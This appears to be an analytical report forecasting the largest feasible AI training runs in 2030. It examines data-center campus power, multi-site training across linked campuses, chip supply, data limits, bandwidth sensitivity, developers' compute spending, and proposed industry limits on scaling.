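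Even Google is now concentrating its computing power in larger campuses. Its site at Goodnight, Texas, should reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s by October 2027, more than all 14 sites had in June 2026. Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* that Google launched another project in the region in June 2026, with over 1 GW of its own wind, solar, storage and gas power. Developers seem to be building the largest campuses they can power quickly, in several places at once.

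### Low, middle and high figures for 2030

The figures below are for the largest US campus by mid-2030 and include overhead. The low and high figures mark roughly an 80 percent range (author's estimates).

| Case | Total power | Power for computing hardware | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5 GW | 1.8–2.1 GW | sites now under construction finish, and nothing larger follows |
| Middle | 5 GW | 3.6–4.2 GW | one of the very large gas-powered campuses reaches about 5 GW |
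| High | 10 GW | 7.1–8.3 GW | Piketon or a project like it is complete |

The low figure is just below the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. Developers could miss it only if they abandoned or sharply cut back well-advanced projects, since Fairwater could finish two years late and still be ready by May 2030.

The middle figure matches the delivered output of GW Ranch, but Hyperion, Piketon and the Wyoming campus could each also reach 5 GW before being built to their full planned size, and only one of the four has to succeed. Growing from about 3 GW in May 2028 to 5 GW in mid-2030 would also be slow by recent standards, equivalent to doubling every 34 months (author's arithmetic). The figure isn't higher because each project needs turbines, pipelines or approvals that it may not get in time.

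A 10 GW campus would need almost everything to go right. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the project in Piketon, Ohio. The last US power plant above 3 GW took about five years to build, and Piketon's would be three times as large, with three and a half years left. However, its developers can start up one group of turbines at a time, so the campus could have several gigawatts in 2030 even if the full 10 GW arrives years later.

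## How sensitive is the ceiling to the multi-site assumption?

Multi-site training would raise the 2030 ceiling about threefold, from 2e29 to 6e29 FLOP, if the largest campus has 5 GW and the leading developer can put 16 GW into one run (author's estimate). At the recent rate of fourfold a year, that increase equals about nine months of growth. The gain nearly vanishes if the developer has little more power than its largest campus supplies, and slow links between campuses can eliminate it. Developers may also stay far below both figures. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than a two-thousandth of the computation that one 5 GW campus could perform in 300 days.

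### Turning power into FLOP

The calculation below follows the 2024 power model in keeping the larger of the single-campus and multi-site results, but it adds a chip limit to each:

- one campus: the smaller of the campus power limit and the chip limit
- several campuses: the smallest of the combined power limit, the chip limit and the link limit

One published estimate is that 5 GW would yield 7e28 FLOP over 100 days with the chips Epoch AI expected by 2030. Another is that 10 GW would yield 5e28 FLOP over the same period with chips already on sale in 2025. The table extends both to 300 days (author's arithmetic).

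| Power | Chips expected by 2030 | Chips on sale in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 2e29 | 8e28 |
| 10 GW | 4e29 | 1.5e29 |
| 20 GW | 8e29 | 3e29 |
| 45 GW | 2e30 | 7e29 |

The first column assumes chips that do about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as the 2025 ones, and slightly higher utilization. That looks achievable. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that leading AI chips have become 40 percent more efficient each year, and a broader set 26 percent. At those rates, a 2.6-fold improvement takes three to four years (author's arithmetic). A developer that fills its campuses gradually will still have some older chips in 2030, so its total would fall between the two columns.

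Better chips raise the ceiling but hardly change what a developer gains from extra campuses, because both columns grow in proportion to power. The rest of the calculation uses the first column.

### When chips run out before power

A developer needs chips as well as power. In 2024, Epoch AI identified the main bottlenecks in chip production as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. It expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Its median projection gave one developer the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 GPUs for a training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million GPUs, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

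According to the table above, 21 GW would reach 9e29 FLOP in 300 days. If 9e29 FLOP were a fixed limit, power beyond 21 GW would not raise the ceiling. Multi-site training could then raise it by a factor of about four over a 5 GW campus, or about two over a 10 GW campus. At fourfold growth a year, those gains equal about a year and half a year of growth, respectively (author's arithmetic).

But this comparison mixes runs of different lengths. The 2024 chip estimate is for runs of two to nine months, and 100 million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization would reach 9e29 FLOP in about 130 days. In 300 days, the same chips would reach 2e30 FLOP, which would require nearly 50 GW (author's arithmetic). The median chip supply is therefore enough for the whole multi-site power range when the runs are equally long. This agrees with the 2024 report's conclusion that power would probably run out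 first and chips second.

Slow growth in chip production would affect the ceiling more than the multi-site assumption does. With only 20 million H100-equivalents, a developer could perform about 4e29 FLOP in 300 days, roughly what a 10 GW campus could do. A developer with a 10 GW campus would then have no chips left for a second one.

### Data and the latency wall

Two other limits apply wherever the chips are. One is the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed, which is enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule. With images, video and repeated use of the same material included, the supply by 2030 could be between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

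The low end of that range is below what one 5 GW campus could do in 300 days. Under the same rule, a 2e29 FLOP run would need about 840 trillion tokens, and a 6e29 FLOP run would need 1.4 quadrillion (author's arithmetic). Mixture-of-experts models could use up the available text in runs up to ten times smaller. If text is that scarce, a second campus would not allow a larger conventional run.

If human text runs short, developers could have models write more training text. The 2024 report speculatively estimates that this would roughly double the computation for a run. The estimate relies on an earlier finding that a model reasoning step by step uses ten times as much computation per answer and gives answers as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much. A smaller model could therefore write text good enough to train a larger one, using about as much computation as the training.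 Writing text needs little synchronization, so a shortage of human text could make extra campuses more useful.

The "latency wall" arises because every batch must pass through the model's layers in order, forward and then backward. This delay is separate from the one between campuses. Epoch AI estimated that the chips in one server need at least 110 microseconds per layer, no matter how many servers the developer adds. Larger models have more layers and need more training steps, so a large enough run cannot finish in time. The 2024 report put that limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. A later Epoch AI paper puts it near 2e31 FLOP, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Even a 300-day run at 45 GW would stay below all of these figures.

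### Changing one input at a time

Slower links only make the chips wait longer, so the link limit is gradual. The model below calculates this waiting time the same way as for the 23-site design, assuming that sending and computing don't overlap.

The starting case uses these values:

- **Largest campus:** 5 GW, the middle forecast for mid-2030.
- **Power for one run across all sites:** 16 GW, or 26 percent of the 60 GW that AI data centers may have in the United States.
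- **Links:** 6 Pbps on a 4,800 km ring.
- **Model:** a mixture of experts with 18 parameters for every active one.
- **Batch:** 2 billion tokens, from the same growth rule that gave 1.1 billion for the smaller 23-site run.
- **Length:** 300 days.

Each row of the table changes one of these values (author's arithmetic). "None" means the developer would do better to train on its largest campus alone.

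| Change | One campus | Several campuses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 2.1e29 | 6.1e29 | 2.9× |
| Largest campus has 2.5 GW | 1.1e29 | 6.1e29 | 5.8× |
| Largest campus has 10 GW | 4.2e29 | 6.1e29 | 1.4× |
| Run gets 10% of US AI power (6 GW) | 2.1e29 | 2.4e29 | 1.2× |
| Run gets 40% of US AI power (24 GW) | 2.1e29 | 8.7e29 | 4.1× |
| Links of 51 Tbps | 2.1e29 | 5e28 | none |
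| Links of 136 Tbps | 2.1e29 | 1.2e29 | none |
| Links of 1 Pbps | 2.1e29 | 4.1e29 | 2.0× |
| Batch of 400 million tokens | 2.1e29 | 4.4e29 | 2.1× |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 2.1e29 | 1.5e29 | none |
| Several campuses lose another 20% of chip time | 2.1e29 | 4.9e29 | 2.3× |
| Several campuses lose another 40% of chip time | 2.1e29 | 3.6e29 | 1.7× |
| Run lasts 100 days | 7e28 | 2.0e29 | 2.9× |
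| Only 20 million H100-equivalents | 2.1e29 | 3.9e29 | 1.9× |

**Power.** With fast links, the gain from using several campuses is roughly the developer's total power for the run divided by the power of its largest campus. The total is harder to forecast because it depends on company decisions as well as construction. For example, a run could get about 6 GW if the developer held an eighth of US AI power and devoted 80 percent of it to the run. It could also get about 6 GW if the developer held a third and split it evenly between training, experiments and serving users, which is roughly how Epoch AI says the industry divides its power now. In either case, adding a second campus would help little if the largest campus had 5 GW, and not at all if it had 10 GW.

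The 2024 report's central estimate of 8 GW gives only a 1.5-fold gain over a 5 GW campus (author's arithmetic). Most of the threefold gain in the starting case therefore depends on the newer, higher forecasts of US AI power.

**Bandwidth.** In the starting case, multi-site training begins to raise the ceiling at about 280 Tbps, twice the capacity of WhiteFiber's 136 Tbps link (author's arithmetic). Above that, the benefit grows quickly before leveling off. Increasing bandwidth from 1 to 6 Pbps raises the ceiling by nearly half, but increasing it from 6 to 20 Pbps raises the ceiling by only 7 percent.

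The 280 Tbps threshold applies to a very sparse model, which is unusually hard to synchronize. A conventional model with the same number of active parameters has a gradient one-eighteenth the size, so even 136 Tbps links would allow a 2.5-fold gain. With DiLoCo, sites that exchanged updates every 30 steps could also use those links to perform 5.8e29 FLOP. Subtracting 10 percent for the lower quality seen in the largest test with four copies leaves the equivalent of 5.2e29 FLOP (author's arithmetic). Slow links therefore rule out multi-site training only if the developer insists on synchronizing a very sparse model exactly.

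**Batch size.** With 6 Pbps links, the threshold is about 100 million tokens per batch (author's arithmetic). DeepSeek-V3's 63 million and the 60 million that the 2024 report assumed are both below it. Large batches also need extra text, which a FLOP total doesn't show, so a multi-site run that depends on huge batches may produce a worse model than its total suggests.

The two rows for lost chip time count only losses that a single campus would avoid, such as those from cut cables or coordination between sites. They leave out ordinary chip failures, which also increase with the number of chips. Several campuses would have to lose about 65 percent more of their chip time before one 5 GW campus did better (author's arithmetic).

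A shorter run lowers the single-campus and multi-site ceilings by the same proportion, so the gain from using several sites stays the same. But the developer could use the extra campuses to finish sooner instead of performing more FLOP. With 16 GW across its sites, it could finish in about 100 days a run that would take 300 days on one 5 GW campus. Saving that time may be more useful than training a larger model, because a 300-day run that ends in 2030 has to start by early March of that year and use methods chosen before then.

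Some assumptions have a larger effect when changed together than separately. With 1 Pbps links, the 2024 expectation for sites in different regions, multi-site training still doubles the ceiling of a 5 GW campus but adds nothing to that of a 10 GW campus. At the other extreme, a developer with 24 GW and no campus larger than 2.5 GW could raise its ceiling eightfold by training across campuses, equivalent to about 18 months of growth (author's arithmetic).

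### Forecasts of power per run

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in 2025 that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW (10th to 90th percentile). Unlike the 2024 ceiling, this forecast projects how much power developers would want if current trends continued, without modeling in detail whether utilities could supply it.

The forecast starts with computation growing fourfold to fivefold a year. Dividing that by the expected improvements in efficiency and increases in run length gives Epoch AI's estimate that power will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. Run length causes much of the uncertainty. If competition prevents developers from training for longer, they might build larger clusters to keep up the pace or accept slower growth in computation.

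A single campus could supply the low end of the range, 4 GW. The high end, 16 GW, exceeds the most optimistic forecast for a single campus in 2030, so it would almost certainly require several. Between those figures, the need for several campuses depends on whether the largest one reaches 5 or 10 GW.

Epoch AI describes training across locations as "increasingly technically feasible" and cites Google DeepMind's use of several campuses. It also expects companies to keep building multi-gigawatt sites. The upper half of the forecast is hard to imagine without multi-site training, though the forecast as a whole does not rely on it.

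### How far current runs are from the ceiling

These forecasts assume that the largest runs keep growing about fourfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

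The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion. It covers "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Other developers may also need more computation for similar results. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

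A run of 1e26 FLOP needs very little power compared with the 2030 estimates. At the efficiency of chips sold in 2025, it would take about 20 MW for 100 days. The largest campus operating in late 2026 could finish it in less than two days using all its chips at 30 percent utilization (author's arithmetic). Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the real requirement is higher, but no model of this size needs a second campus for power.

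Whether the 2030 trend reaches the ceiling depends on which current run it starts from. The next table applies fourfold annual growth to three starting points (author's arithmetic). xAI's Grok 4 was the largest run Epoch AI knew of in October 2025. The second figure is a guess by Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, about a larger Anthropic model due to start training in January 2027.

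| Starting point | FLOP | Projected run in 2030 | Compared with one 5 GW campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5e26 | 5e29 | 2.4 times its limit |
| Nesov's guess, early 2027 | 1.5e27 | 1e29 | about half its limit |
| Upper bound for most Claude models, 2026 | 1e26 | 3e28 | about an eighth of its limit |

Only the projection from Grok 4 needs more than one campus. The last row is the least suitable as a forecast of the largest run, because it leaves out Anthropic's biggest models. Before the disclosure, Nesov's guess was 6e27, which would have led to a projection of 4e29 in 2030, also more than one campus could perform. A single revision to one company's numbers can therefore change whether the trend requires multi-site training.

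### Where the rest of the computation goes

Small training runs do not mean that Anthropic has few chips. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

The final training runs can account for only a small part of the research share. A run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy one of the 72-GPU racks in Epoch AI's 10 GW example for about 29 years, or 10,700 racks for a day. If a $3 million rack lasts four years, the run would use about $22 million of hardware (author's arithmetic). Buildings, power and the cloud provider's profit would raise the cost, perhaps several times, but a dozen such runs would still cost far less than Anthropic's research bill. The rest could have paid for experiments,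 synthetic data, larger models and unreleased models. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was similar but less lopsided, with about a tenth of its research computation going to final runs.

Experiments, synthetic data generation and serving users all divide easily among campuses, so a company can use 16 GW across many sites without ever training one model on all of it. This weakens the assumption that one run will get most of a developer's power.

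Reinforcement learning could also reduce the need for tight synchronization between campuses. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of capabilities. Training after pretraining evidently improved them a good deal, and much of that work can run at separate sites. If this training keeps growing faster than pretraining, a developer could approach the multi-site ceiling in total FLOP while tightly synchronizing only one campus.

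### Would developers pay for a run near the ceiling?

Multi-site training does not make buildings or servers cheaper. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices for both, 5 GW would cost about $120 billion and 16 GW about $380 billion (author's arithmetic). The 2024 report gave a similar estimate of about $200 billion in hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP, or half that if the run took twice as long.

Spread over four years, the 16 GW system would cost about $95 billion a year before electricity. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. One more year of fourfold growth would take Anthropic past the system's annual cost, and two would take it to $640 billion a year (author's arithmetic).

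Opinions differ on how long such growth can last. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth feasible in investment, data, hardware and energy, but lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. A large 2030 run is possible under both views, but a developer that can afford only 5 GW gains nothing from being able to train across several campuses.

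Multi-site training could also help with another constraint, construction time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger data centers take longer to build, and gives the example of Meta's Hyperion, which it says will take four to five years. Meta is now on course to have 1.6 GW of hardware there in 2028, earlier than the article projected. Still, a developer can build several medium-sized campuses at once instead of waiting for one very large one. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* allows for only a tenfold increase in GPUs over four years if the infrastructure takes that long to build, and it explicitly assumes that developers cannot train efficiently across sites. Relaxing that assumption would weaken its case for a slowdown, although developers would still need the chips.

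Developers might also choose to stop short of the compute ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits", based partly on pretraining loss, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss, including that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic prefers to combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and its role in developing new AI systems. If companies adopted either kind of limit, extra campuses could help them reach it sooner but would not let them train beyond it.
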